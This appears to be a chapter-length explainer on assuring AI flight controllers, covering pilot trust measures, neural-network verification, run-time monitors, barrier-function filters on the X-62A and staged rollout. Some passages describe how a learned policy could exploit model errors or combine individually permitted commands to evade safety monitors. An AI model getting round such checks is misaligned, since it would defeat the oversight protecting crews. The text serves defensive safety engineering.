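In *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022) tried to measure pilots' trust in autonomy during live flight. Nine pilots each took part in nine scenarios. An autonomous agent controlled the aircraft in a dogfight while the pilot monitored it and worked on a separate mission-management task. The researchers, from the University of Iowa and Collins Aerospace, recorded eye movements, mental workload and performance on the task. They derived three possible signs of trust from these measurements: whether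 the pilot disengaged the autonomy, how much the pilot checked on it, and how hard the pilot was working. They validated these signs against conventional questionnaires.

Each sign is ambiguous on its own. A pilot may stop checking because the autonomy seems reliable, or because the other task has become too demanding. The questionnaires help separate these explanations, but they measure only what the pilot feels. Highland and colleagues say that future work must still sort measured trust into appropriate trust, over-trust and under-trust.

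*Trust* is a person's willingness to rely on a policy. *Trustworthiness* is how well the policy deserves that reliance in the situation at hand. Over-trust means leaving the policy in control when it is about to fail, and under-trust means taking over when it would have done well. One pilot can make both errors. Suppose, as an invented example, that a policy makes a dangerous mistake in 10 of 100 dogfights, and that two pilots each take over 10 times:

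| | Pilot A | Pilot B |
|---|---|---|
| Took over, policy was failing | 9 | 2 |
| Took over, policy was sound | 1 | 8 |
| Left it alone, policy was failing | 1 | 8 |
| Left it alone, policy was sound | 89 | 82 |

Both pilots disengage the autonomy equally often and might report the same level of trust. Pilot B misses eight failures and interrupts eight sound manoeuvres. If B trusted the autonomy more in general, B would interrupt fewer sound manoeuvres but miss more failures, and less trust would do the reverse. Pilot B needs better information about when the policy is likely to fail.

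*Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft* (Smith and Schnell, 2026) reports a later experiment on a system designed to direct pilots' attention between the autonomy and their other combat tasks. The pilots flew live combat manoeuvres in which the autonomy's control of the aircraft was simulated. They performed the other tasks better, trusted the autonomy more and had a lower workload with the system than without it.

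The improvement in performance and workload is useful. The rise in trust is harder to interpret, because it is an improvement only if the pilots had trusted the autonomy too little before. If they had already trusted it too much, a further rise would be a concern. Pilots can also have good reasons for relying on the autonomy that have little to do with the policy, as when test pilots of the X-62A fighter rely on a separate system that can override the policy.

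Diagnosing over-trust or under-trust requires separate evidence of how good the policy is. Google's chip designers, for example, were slow to trust AlphaChip, and whether that was under-trust depends on the disputed comparison with older methods. For pilots, an experimenter could create the evidence by scripting some dangerous mistakes and some manoeuvres that look wrong but are sound, then counting how often each pilot intervenes in each case. A setup like Smith and Schnell's, where the autonomy is not really flying, would be a fairly safe place to try this.

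## Proving properties of a neural-network controller

*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a system has a stated property under stated assumptions. It covers every situation in a stated range, whereas experts can judge only the decisions they see, and a search for failures tries only some situations. The proof also does not depend on whether the policy's decisions look sensible to anyone.

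### What a proof needs

Someone first has to write the property as a formula. "The aircraft avoids collisions" is too vague, but "the network never advises holding course when another aircraft is directly ahead and within a given distance" is precise enough. The proof also needs a range of inputs and an exact copy of the network. If the property concerns what happens over time, the proof needs equations for how the machine behaves as well.

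*Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes temporal logic, a notation with operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". In the paper's example, a robot must keep returning to two offices, never enter the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. Requirements like these are hard to express through rewards or demonstrations.

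A verification program then looks for an input in the range that breaks the property. It may find one, prove that none exists, or run out of time.

### A network with two neurons

Many networks are built from ReLUs, units that pass on a positive number unchanged and turn a negative one into zero. Take a network with one input x, between −0.5 and 0.5, and the output

ReLU(x + 1) − ReLU(x + 0.5)

Suppose the property is that the output never exceeds 1. The sums x + 1 and x + 0.5 are never negative in this range, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged. The output is therefore always (x + 1) − (x + 0.5) = 0.5, which satisfies the property.

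*Interval arithmetic*, the simplest way to bound a network's output, tracks only the smallest and largest value of each unit. The first ReLU lies between 0.5 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 1, so the method returns a range from 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 to 1.5 − 0 = 1.5. The upper end would require x to be 0.5 in one unit and −0.5 in the other. This is impossible because both units share the same x, but the method does not account for this. It therefore fails to prove a property that is true, so a failed proof of this kind is not evidence of a fault in the network.

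Splitting the input range helps. If the program treats x below zero and x above zero separately, it computes an output range of 0 to 1 for each half, which is enough. With n equal pieces, the output range is 0.5 ± 1/n, so proving a limit of 0.51 would take 100 pieces. For a network with five inputs, each cut into 100 pieces, the program would have to check ten billion boxes.

Better methods bound each unit by a linear formula in x, so x cancels in this example and the answer is exactly 0.5. They still lose precision when a ReLU's input z can have either sign. If z lies between −1 and 1, the tightest straight line above the ReLU is (z + 1)/2, which allows an output of 0.5 at z = 0, where the true output is 0. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the best programs combine splitting with linear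 bounds calculated on graphics processors.

*Exact solving* uses the fact that each ReLU is either on or off. Fixing the state of every ReLU makes the whole network linear, so a standard method can then settle the question. But 300 ReLUs have 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 10<sup>90</sup>, combinations of states. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) proved that the general problem is NP-complete, so probably no method is fast in every case. The paper's program, also called Reluplex, lets some ReLUs temporarily have inconsistent inputs and outputs while it looks for a violation. It repairs them one at a time, and splits a ReLU into separate "on" and "off" cases only after repairing it five times. After it had split about a tenth of the ReLUs, the bounds often determined the states of all the others.

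### The ACAS Xu networks

ACAS Xu tells an unmanned aircraft how to turn to avoid another aircraft. Its developers first stored the advice in a table of more than two gigabytes, and this size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware. An experimental version replaces the table with 45 neural networks that take up less than three megabytes in total. Each network has 300 ReLUs and takes five inputs: the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its relative heading, and the two aircraft's speeds. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. Earlier testing had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give wrong advice for inputs that lie between the tested ones.

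Katz and colleagues ran 171 checks of ten properties, some on one network and others on many. Reluplex proved the property in 130 of them, found a counterexample in 36 and ran out of time in 5. The 41 proofs of the first property took about 110 hours in total.

Of the 36 counterexamples, 35 violated the same property, which required that "clear of conflict" never get the worst score when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. The networks tend to repeat their previous advisory, and the researchers learned that this behaviour was acceptable, so the property was too strict. The other counterexample was a real fault. When the previous advisory was a weak left turn and there was plenty of vertical separation, one network should have either continued the turn or declared the conflict over. Reluplex found an input where it did neither and disagreed with the original table. Simulations had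 shown the same discrepancy, and the plan was to retrain the network.

In the 2026 competition, three programs settled all 186 ACAS Xu checks, with 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples, under a limit of 116 seconds per check. Faster hardware accounts for some of the improvement since 2017.

A network's number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a proof will be. The winning program, α,β-CROWN, proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters, but settled only 38 of 60 checks on a set of other image classifiers that included deliberately hard cases. Several programs settled every check on a 203,000-parameter network for steering a taxiing aircraft. That network includes an image generator in place of the camera, so the proofs cover only the views the generator can produce.

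Verification programs can also be wrong. The fourth-placed program, NeuralSAT, received 94 penalties for results that were incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. On one set of image classifiers, a program called ACT reported 200 proofs out of 200, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. ACT may have been better at this task, but the designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so a false proof would have been hard to detect. Rounding errors are another weakness, and Katz and colleagues say their own program does not fully guard against them. The competition's organisers want programs to eventually produce proofs that other software can check. Such checks matter more as AI writes the verifiers. The runner-up, Vibecheck, was built with Claude Code over two months, although it received no penalties on the main set of benchmarks.

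### Behaviour over time

The ACAS Xu proofs cover single advisories and do not show that an aircraft following a series of advisories avoids a collision. *Reachability analysis* can check whether a controller stays safe over a series of commands. It starts from a set of possible states, bounds every command the network could give in any of them, and uses the machine's equations to bound every state that could follow. It then repeats this from the new set. If no set touches the unsafe region, the controller is safe for the period covered.

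Any overestimate at one step carries over to the next. If each step widened the set by an extra 10%, the set would be about 2.6 times its true width after 10 steps and 117 times after 50.

Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, tested four programs on 12 control tasks. These are some of the results for CORA, a program from the Technical University of Munich:

| Task | Hidden layers of the controller | State variables | Period | Result |
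|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor reaches and holds a height | 3 of 64 units | 12 | 5 s | Proved in 33 s |
| Robot avoids an obstacle, ordinary training | 2 of 64 units | 4 | 6 s | Proved in 412 s |
| Same task, training for robustness | 2 of 64 units | 4 | 6 s | Proved in 2 s |
| Spacecraft keeps to a speed limit while docking | 2 of 256 units | 4 | 40 s | Undecided |

The docking controller looked stable in simulation, but the calculated set of reachable states grew until it was useless. The two robot controllers have the same size and task, so developers can make a proof much easier by training the controller with the proof in mind.

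These controllers are small. The quadrotor's network has about 9,000 parameters and makes 50 decisions in five seconds. The plasma policy on TCV was about 30 times as large and made decisions a thousand times as often, and the physics of the plasma is much harder to write down. A full proof for a controller like that still looks far beyond these methods.

A proof about behaviour over time also depends on its model of everything outside the network. VerticalCAS, a relative of ACAS Xu, advises a pilot to climb or descend, and the pilot chooses an acceleration within a permitted range. In one encounter, the aircraft starts about 130 feet above another and is descending towards it at 22.5 feet per second. CORA proved that the two stay at least 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds if the pilot always picks the middle acceleration. They do not stay that far apart if the pilot always picks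 the acceleration that brings them closest together. In their report on the 2025 competition, Manzanas Lopez and Althoff note that results differed on two tasks because one program, immrax, abstracted the problem differently.

### Confidence instead of proof

*Statistical model checking* gives up certainty in exchange for scale. The tester draws scenarios at random, runs the controller in a simulator and counts failures. The calculation is the one for an unbroken run of wins, solved for the number of runs. To claim with confidence 1 − δ that the failure rate is at most ε, the tester needs N independent runs without a failure, where

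N ≥ log δ / log(1 − ε)

With ε and δ both at 1%, this gives 459 runs, whatever the size of the network.

The 459 runs must also test a single, finished policy. Suppose a developer tests ten policies, each failing just over 1% of the time. Each has nearly a 1% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one passes is almost 10%.

*SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, July 2026) built this kind of test into training. The method makes random changes to a network's parameters and moves towards the changes that work best on a small set of scenarios. It then tests the policy on new random scenarios, adds any failures to the training set and starts again. A policy passes only if it breaks no safety rule and never scores below a promised minimum. The test requires well over 1,000 successful runs in a row. A policy that fails 1% of the time would manage that less than once in 20,000 attempts,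 so repeating the test a few times is unlikely to let such a policy through.

On Humanoid, a simulated walking robot, the certified minimum score was 12,240, above other methods' best reported average of 11,888. On the four-legged Ant, the certified minimum was 6,505, below the best reported average of 10,133. Curcio and colleagues also tested 25 published policies for safety alone, and only 6 passed. In six tasks with a speed limit, their own policies had no violations. Most competing methods had violations, but one had none on Humanoid and a higher average score.

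The paper's claim that the humanoid "never falls regardless of its initial state" is stronger than its certificate, which gives 99% confidence that the robot falls or misses its minimum score in at most 1% of scenarios. Training the controller took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, or about 10,900 hours on one, while the other methods needed 5 to 20 hours on a single graphics processor. All the results come from simulation, so the certificate applies to a real robot only as far as the simulator is accurate.

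### Aviation certification

Aircraft makers have a practical reason to want proofs because they need a regulator's approval. In the competition report, the avionics company Collins Aerospace calls checking a network's correctness and robustness a crucial step in showing that the network has no unintended functions. The company contributed three networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last, and seven programs settled all 62 checks on them. In 2023, it also published a report with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) on using formal methods for learned components.

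A proof is likely to be only one part of an application. In guidance published in 2024, EASA also asks for evidence about the training data and process. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), in a roadmap from the same year, distinguishes networks that are fixed before use from those that keep learning in service. The distinction matters because a proof about one set of parameters no longer applies once they change. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for learned components in aviation.

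### Safe decisions and good ones

Wan and colleagues point out that a formal guarantee is only as good as its criteria, its estimates of the machine's state and its assumptions about how the machine moves. Even when all of these are right, the policy may make poor decisions. Three of the ACAS Xu properties require the network never to report "clear of conflict" in two kinds of encounter with an aircraft directly ahead, and to advise a strong right turn when an aircraft approaches closely from the left. A network that always advised a strong right turn would satisfy all three. Other properties forbid unnecessary turns and would rule out that network, but a list of properties excludes only the bad behaviour that somebody thought to describe. A robustness proof has a similar weakness, since it shows that small changes to the input leave the advice unchanged, which can also be true of bad advice.

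Proofs can show that a controller achieves some goals, as well as that it stays within limits. The quadrotor proof shows that the aircraft reaches its target height, and the SMC-ES certificate includes a minimum score. Neither shows that the policy chose better than an expert would have. For ACAS Xu, engineers could compare the networks with the original table, but a policy that outperforms every known method has no such reference. If such a policy makes a strange move, a proof can show that the move stays within the stated limits, but someone still has to determine by other means whether it was a good move.

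A proof remains useful as the policy improves, unlike an expert's objection. If engineers can prove that no command will take an aircraft below a minimum height, a pilot who dislikes an unfamiliar manoeuvre has one less reason to stop it. For policies too large to analyse, engineers can try to prove the same limit for a simpler mechanism that overrides the policy, such as one based on a barrier function.

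## Limiting the controller while it runs on the X-62A fighter

*Run-time assurance* allows a machine to use a policy that engineers cannot prove safe. While the policy issues commands, a separate monitor compares the machine's state with a list of limits. When the state is close to a limit, a fallback corrects the command or takes over. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor and the fallback, and they don't have to start again whenever the policy changes.

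The same arrangement can protect human pilots. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student who lost consciousness in May 2016 while turning an F-16 at nearly 9 g. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS, a system that predicts collisions with the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system acts on the jet's predicted path, so it didn't need to identify the cause of the dive.

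### Safety trips

The X-62A, also known as VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out experimental control systems. *VISTA NF-16D Programmable Display System Development* (Bailey and Landers, 1998) explains that the experimental system runs in parallel with the normal F-16 controls, and that a safety pilot can take over at any time. Researchers can therefore fly software they have not extensively verified. According to Edwards Air Force Base, researchers can design new control laws, try them in a simulator and fly them on the same day.

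The Air Current reports that the aircraft's safety system dates from the late 1990s and monitors more than 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one of them, a *safety trip* disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and gives control to the safety pilot.

The limits form a small *operating envelope*, a range of conditions known to be safe, inside the larger one that an F-16 can handle. The gap gives the safety pilot room to recover. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) gives examples of what the trips may monitor, including airspeed, roll rate, the load on the aircraft in g, the angle at which the wings meet the air, and how far and how fast the control surfaces move.

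In September 2023, an AI flew the X-62A in dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot and one of the safety pilots, told The Air Current that the AI agents were "completely unproven robots", but he described every flight as low risk, meaning no more dangerous than flying an F-16 normally. The engineers had not changed the safety trips when they installed the AI, and Gray trusted the trips to protect the aircraft. He added that a trip can be disconcerting, because things still seem to be going wrong at first and only slowly get better.

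The school's commandant, James Valpiani, went further in Airman Magazine's *The AI Test Force*, saying that the aircraft and crew are "never really at risk". Gray's version is more accurate, since flying an F-16 normally carries some risk. Gray's classification concerns how dangerous the flight is, so it isn't evidence that the AI flew well.

The trips do not cover every danger in a dogfight. The example variables do not include the distance to another aircraft, so avoiding a collision probably depended on the AI's training, the rules of the exercise and the pilots. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the safety pilots never had to disengage the AI during the dogfights. This is encouraging, but Kohler does not say how many automatic trips occurred, which would show how often the AI approached a limit.

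The arrangement also allowed rapid development. Kohler counts more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. The safety trips worked the same way for every version.

### Correcting a command

A safety trip ends the test. A *control barrier function* lets the policy keep flying and limits how quickly it may approach a boundary. Let h be the margin that remains, such as the height above a minimum altitude. The aircraft must satisfy

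dh/dt ≥ −αh

where α is a positive constant. The left side is the rate at which the margin changes. Far above the floor, the policy may use up the margin quickly. At the floor, h is zero and the aircraft may not descend at all.

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016) chose this kind of condition in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* because earlier conditions were too strict away from the boundary. One required dh/dt ≥ 0 everywhere, which would stop an aircraft from descending even when it was miles above the floor.

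If the policy's command u<sub>des</sub> would break the condition, the filter replaces it with the nearest command that would not. It finds the u that minimises

‖u − u<sub>des</sub>‖²

while satisfying the condition for every limit. The expression adds up the squares of the changes to each command, so where several commands can help, the filter tends to make small changes to all of them.

Suppose, as an invented example, that α is 0.5 per second and the policy keeps asking to descend at 60 metres per second:

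| Height above the floor | Fastest permitted descent | Descent after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 100 m/s | 60 m/s |
| 120 m | 60 m/s | 60 m/s |
| 20 m | 10 m/s | 10 m/s |
| 0 m | 0 m/s | 0 m/s |

The filter does nothing until the aircraft is 120 metres above the floor. It then slows the descent so that the aircraft's height above the floor shrinks as 120e<sup>−0.5t</sup>, which approaches zero but never reaches it.

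α determines how early the filter acts. With α at 0.1, the fastest permitted descent at 200 metres would be only 20 metres per second. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Wabersich, Berkel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a filter for industrial systems with a similar parameter, which engineers can adjust to set how aggressively the filter intervenes.

### When the aircraft cannot obey

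The example assumes that an aircraft can change its rate of descent at once. In reality it has to pull up, and following the rule from 200 metres at 100 metres per second would require an upward acceleration of

α²h = 0.25 × 200 = 50 m/s²

or about 5 g, on top of the 1 g that supports the aircraft's weight. If the aircraft may not exceed 4 g in total, only about 3 g is left to slow the descent, or 29 m/s². The filter then has no command that satisfies both limits. Lowering α to 0.38 would solve the problem at that height, but the aircraft could then descend at only 76 metres per second.

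*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this kind of conflict between safety limits and what the machine can do. For machines with linear equations of motion, it gives tests that identify in advance where a solution exists.

An aircraft can also be within its limits and already beyond saving. At 29 m/s², stopping a descent of 100 metres per second takes

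100²/(2 × 29) = 172 m

An aircraft descending at that speed 150 metres above the floor is still within the altitude limit but can no longer avoid breaking it. The monitor therefore has to check whether the aircraft can still recover, which is a stricter test than checking whether it is above the floor. Auto GCAS does this by predicting the path of the recovery manoeuvre it would fly and comparing that path with a map of the terrain.

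### The Guardrails flights

In *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), Singletary, Cohen and colleagues report what they believe is the first use of barrier functions on a full-size fixed-wing aircraft. Their system, Guardrails, flew on the X-62A between 9 and 20 September 2024. A human pilot gave the commands and deliberately tried to break the limits.

Guardrails does not use the smallest-change calculation. It repeatedly predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a level 180-degree turn immediately, and finds the smallest safety margin m along that path. It then mixes the pilot's command with the one for the turn:

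u = (1 − λ)u<sub>pilot</sub> + λu<sub>turn</sub>

λ = e<sup>−βm</sup>

The constant β sets how sharply control shifts. If β is 1, the turn supplies about 14% of the command at a margin of 2, 61% at a margin of 0.5, and all of it when no margin is left. The system predicts a manoeuvre the aircraft can perform, so it avoids commanding an impossible pull-up as long as the prediction is accurate.

The team tested the limits separately and in combination:

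| Limit | What the pilot did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Load between 0.2 and 4 g | Pulled hard on the stick | Commands stayed within the limit, but the measured load briefly exceeded it by fractions of a g |
| Altitude between 18,700 and 22,700 feet | Tried to climb through the ceiling, then dive through the floor | Both held, with some bouncing near the limits |
| Geofence, an invisible boundary in the air | Flew straight at it, then tried to roll towards it | The aircraft turned parallel to the boundary and stayed inside |
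| Load, altitude floor and geofence together | Tried repeatedly to break them during a ten-minute test | The floor and geofence held, with slight excesses in load |

Guardrails completed all 14 test points in five flights. The test points were deliberate attacks of a few kinds, so the formula for unbroken runs does not apply. The results are good evidence that the system can resist a determined pilot, but weaker evidence about how it handles unusual conditions such as strong wind.

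The excess loads show how the guarantee depends on the model. Guardrails limited the load it commanded, assuming the aircraft would follow without overshooting, but the real aircraft overshot slightly. The model also treats the jet as a single point and ignores wind. Singletary and colleagues suggest allowing an extra margin or using a more detailed model of the controls.

In theory, the guarantee covers commands from either a human or a neural network. But a learned policy can send commands much faster than a person, and in patterns that no test pilot would try. Some of these commands might exploit errors in the model that the guarantee relies on, as the Go adversaries exploited KataGo's mistakes, and the September flights did not test for this.

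*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) comes closer to such a test, though only in simulation. It describes a barrier filter that supervises a neural network flying a detailed model of the X-62A towards another aircraft. In April 2026 the Test Pilot School put another developer's autonomous agent on the real aircraft and tested "enhanced safety rules" that prevent autonomous vehicles from breaking limits set by the user. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* does not describe how the rules work or how well they performed.

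### What the monitor and fallback need

Someone has to know the aircraft's limits and specify them for the controller. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, the AI consistently beat human pilots in early simulations that had no rule against overloading the airframe, and the developers added one before the live flights. The earlier victories are therefore weak evidence of how well the AI would fight within a real aircraft's structural limits.

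The monitor also needs reliable sensors. In an example from the tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues, a failed navigation unit could lead Auto GCAS to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the equipment it relies on and does not intervene if any of it has failed. This prevents a dangerous recovery but leaves the pilot without the system's protection.

The decision to break off has to come early enough to leave time to act. Kohler reports that the dogfighting aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they would have covered the remaining distance in about 1.1 seconds, and a safety pilot who waited until then to take over could have done very little.

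Finally, the fallback must be able to keep the aircraft flying safely, because a fighter cannot brake to a stop as a car can. On the X-62A, a trained pilot on board can take over and fly it as an ordinary F-16. A drone has no pilot on board. Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, examined the XQ-58A, a large drone that neural networks first flew in July 2023. The remote pilot had no direct indication of what the network was doing, and "autonomy mode" did not always mean that the network was in control. The team also could not test the drone's automatic cut-off without flying it into its real altitude and speed limits.

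### Limits that are too tight

A monitor can make a policy safer by removing what made it better than the experts. Suppose, as an invented example, that a policy wins dogfights by turning at 7 g. In a level turn at speed V and a load of n times gravity g, the radius is

R = V²/(g√(n² − 1))

At 200 metres per second, the radius of a level turn is about 590 metres at 7 g and 1,050 metres at 4 g. A 4 g limit therefore makes the policy's tightest turn nearly 80% wider, and its record from unrestricted simulations no longer applies. Testers should compare the policy with experts while the monitor is running.

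Guardrails took some control from the pilot relatively far from the altitude floor. Singletary and colleagues could make it act later, or reduce the bouncing by giving the pilot less control near the limit, but they chose to preserve the pilot's control. Developers might reasonably choose differently for a learned policy.

Engineers can set a limit by experiment, as they did for Auto GCAS. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. The engineers decided from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. One pilot said that a single false alarm would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

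That threshold reflects what human pilots find comfortable. A policy that reacts faster and more accurately than they do might fly safely inside it, and a monitor with the same threshold would then block some of the policy's best manoeuvres. Relaxing the threshold requires evidence about the policy and the aircraft.

A filter can also cause new problems. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) describes how a machine whose original controller would always bring it to its target may, with a filter added, stop somewhere else, circle endlessly or move away without limit. A machine stuck in front of an obstacle is within its limits but has failed at its task. Developers can reduce these problems by training the policy with the filter switched on, so the policy learns to work around the corrections. The flight test that Hobbs and colleagues planned in 2022 would have compared networks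 trained with and without a filter.

### Harm that breaks no limit

The XQ-58A had limits on each command, on altitude and on speed, and a remote pilot could disable the network at any time. Bowers and Thomas still found gaps by assuming that the network could do anything at any moment, then asking whether the safety mechanisms could handle it. The command limits checked each input separately, so they could not prevent a dangerous combination of individually acceptable inputs. They also kept no history, so they would not stop a developing pattern, such as the network rolling the aircraft left and right in growing swings.

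The analysis found these weaknesses; they are not accidents that happened. Bowers and Thomas recommended a mechanism to prevent unsafe manoeuvres. By then the design was fixed, so the test team had to rely on changes to its procedures, which tend to be more restrictive than such a mechanism.

Some dangers depend on how long they last. In the formation flight that Hobbs and colleagues analysed, the following aircraft might cross the turbulent air behind the leader without trouble, but staying there could damage it or cause a loss of control. Losing sight of the leader for a few seconds may also be safe. A strict limit would forbid even brief occurrences of either, so the plan was to discourage them in training and have the safety pilot watch for them.

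Fighter pilots also follow safety and ethical norms that a list of numerical limits may not capture. In Defense One's *An AI took on a human pilot in a DARPA-sponsored dogfight* (2024), Valpiani said that trust in the AI meant that it achieved its objectives while complying with those norms. He also said that some of its behaviour differed from what the team had expected. According to Breaking Defense (2024), DARPA said in a video that the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. DARPA was assessing its own programme, however, and these norms leave more room for judgement than a 4 g limit does.

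When pilots notice a controller's bad habit, they can sometimes help engineers write a rule to correct it. Shield AI's *Autonomy for the World* describes how pilots recommended linking an AI's closing speed to its distance from the opponent, to make its approaches steadier when using the gun. The company added this to the training and reports that later tests were safer and more precise. But a policy may stay well within every limit and still lose a fight because it turns away from an opponent it should have attacked.

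## Widening the controller's authority in stages

Run-time limits can protect an aircraft from a policy's worst commands, but someone still has to decide how much of the flying the policy should do. A *staged rollout* gives the policy more authority step by step, based on evidence from each previous step. Some faults appear only in live use, and it is better to find them while a person is watching and the old controller is ready to take over.

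### The stages and the rules between them

A rollout often has four stages. The rules in this table are examples, and each team would have to set its own numbers.

| Stage | What the policy does | Evidence for advancing | Reason to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | Recommends actions that people carry out or reject | Results are at least as good when people follow the advice | The advice breaks a known limit or relies on faulty data |
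| Supervised action | Acts while a person watches and can take over | An agreed number of runs in varied conditions, with every takeover explained | A takeover that nobody can explain |
| Limited autonomy | Acts without constant supervision, inside narrow limits | Better results than the incumbent controller in a fair comparison | A broken limit, or worse results than the incumbent for an agreed period |
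| Wider autonomy | Acts within wider limits or in harder conditions | The same comparison, repeated in the new conditions | Any of the above, or a change that the old evidence does not cover |

The team should write down its rules for continuing or going back before each stage starts, because after months of work almost any result can look good enough to continue. The team can go back to the incumbent controller only if it still works and people still know how to use it.

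While the controller only gives advice, some of its decisions go untested because, as with patient records, nobody finds out what would have happened if the experts had followed the recommendations they rejected.

### The X-62A from 2022 to 2026

AI began flying the X-62A at the stage of supervised action. After the simulated AlphaDogfight Trials, DARPA had planned to fly the policies on scaled-down aircraft. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) explains that the programme instead went straight to the full-size fighter, which saved a year or more. A safety pilot and the automatic safety trips protected the aircraft.

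| Tests | What was new | Opponent | Source of the policy's information | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | AI flew a full-size fighter | Simulated aircraft | Simulation | Details of the differences from simulation |
| September 2023 | Dogfights with a crewed aircraft | F-16 | Data sent by the F-16 | Who won |
| Autumn 2025 | Missile evasion | Simulated missiles | Simulation | How often the policies escaped |
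| April 2026 | The AI locked on to its target | Crewed T-38 trainer | Infrared sensor on the X-62A | Number of failed attempts |

**First flights.** Edwards Air Force Base's *DoD artificial intelligence agents successfully pilot fighter jet* describes 12 flights between 1 and 16 December 2022. Some policies fought simulated opponents at close range, and others fought one too far away to see. Engineers could replace one policy with another in minutes. Ryan Hefron, who managed the programme for DARPA, reported no major issues but some differences from the simulations. *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power* (2023), published by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, gives a total of more than 17 hours of AI flight.

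In the September 2023 dogfights, the policies first defended, then attacked, then met the crewed F-16 head-on. According to The War Zone's *Next big challenge for AI dogfighting is keeping track of enemies*, the F-16 sent its position and movement to the X-62A over a data link. A real enemy would not share this data. Valpiani, the school's commandant, said that the team wanted to isolate one variable at a time. Hefron pointed out that the data was noisier than in simulation. Even with this help, the team found many differences from the simulations.

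A project with a much smaller aircraft shows why isolating variables was sensible. In *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026), researchers trained a drone to intercept another aircraft. When early flights failed, they could not tell whether the policy or the drone's tracking of the target was at fault. They went back to an easier test with a target that existed only in software. The drone could intercept it, which showed that the policy had transferred to real flight.

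Valpiani declined to say who won the dogfights, citing national security. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) reports that some versions of the AI were already beating human pilots, but gives no scores. In The War Zone's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*, the co-founder of Shield AI, one of the developers, claimed a 99.9% win rate without saying who the opponents were or what rules applied. The public evidence therefore shows that AI could fly safely near a crewed fighter under supervision, but not that it could outfight the pilot.

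**Missile evasion.** The next new task given to an AI, in autumn 2025, was evading a simulated missile. (Singletary and colleagues had flown Guardrails on the aircraft a year earlier, but with a human pilot giving the commands.) According to Aerospace America, Lockheed Martin developed dozens of policies in simplified simulations with randomly varied conditions. The best moved on to more detailed simulators, and at least five were tested on the aircraft over about six flights. The crew took off, chose a policy and a scenario on a tablet, and gave the policy control for only that short task. They took back control when the simulated missile had hit or missed, or when the aircraft exceeded a safety limit.

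Escape was impossible in some scenarios. Participants said the project was testing whether the training carried over to real flight, and two Air Force officers who took part agreed with Lockheed Martin that it did. Only Lockheed Martin's *Flying Tactical AI From Classroom to Cockpit* (2026) reports more than 100 test points and describes the transfer as "robust". In Defense One's *Air Force test pilots used tactical AI to evade a missile* (2026), a Lockheed Martin executive says the aircraft responded appropriately "to keep the pilot alive". The missile was simulated, so this claim depends on how accurate the simulation was.

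**Intercepts.** *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) noted that the X-62A's tests lacked real sensors and uncooperative opponents, among other things. By April 2026 the aircraft could use an infrared sensor to find and approach a T-38. The AI now both locked on to the target and flew the aircraft. In the earlier dogfights, people had locked on while the AI flew, a spokesman told Air & Space Forces Magazine for *AI-Driven X-62 Intercepts Crewed Jets in Test*.

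The figure of 27 intercepts in eight flights comes from Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). Kohler's statement for the Air Force confirms the intercepts but gives no number. If no attempt failed, the formula for unbroken runs would support a lower bound of just under 90% on the success rate. But Lockheed Martin does not report the number of attempts, whether the T-38 tried to escape, or how well a human pilot would have done. The Air Force plans to finish installing a radar by the end of 2026 and to resume more elaborate tests in early 2027.

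### From advice to control in Google's data centres

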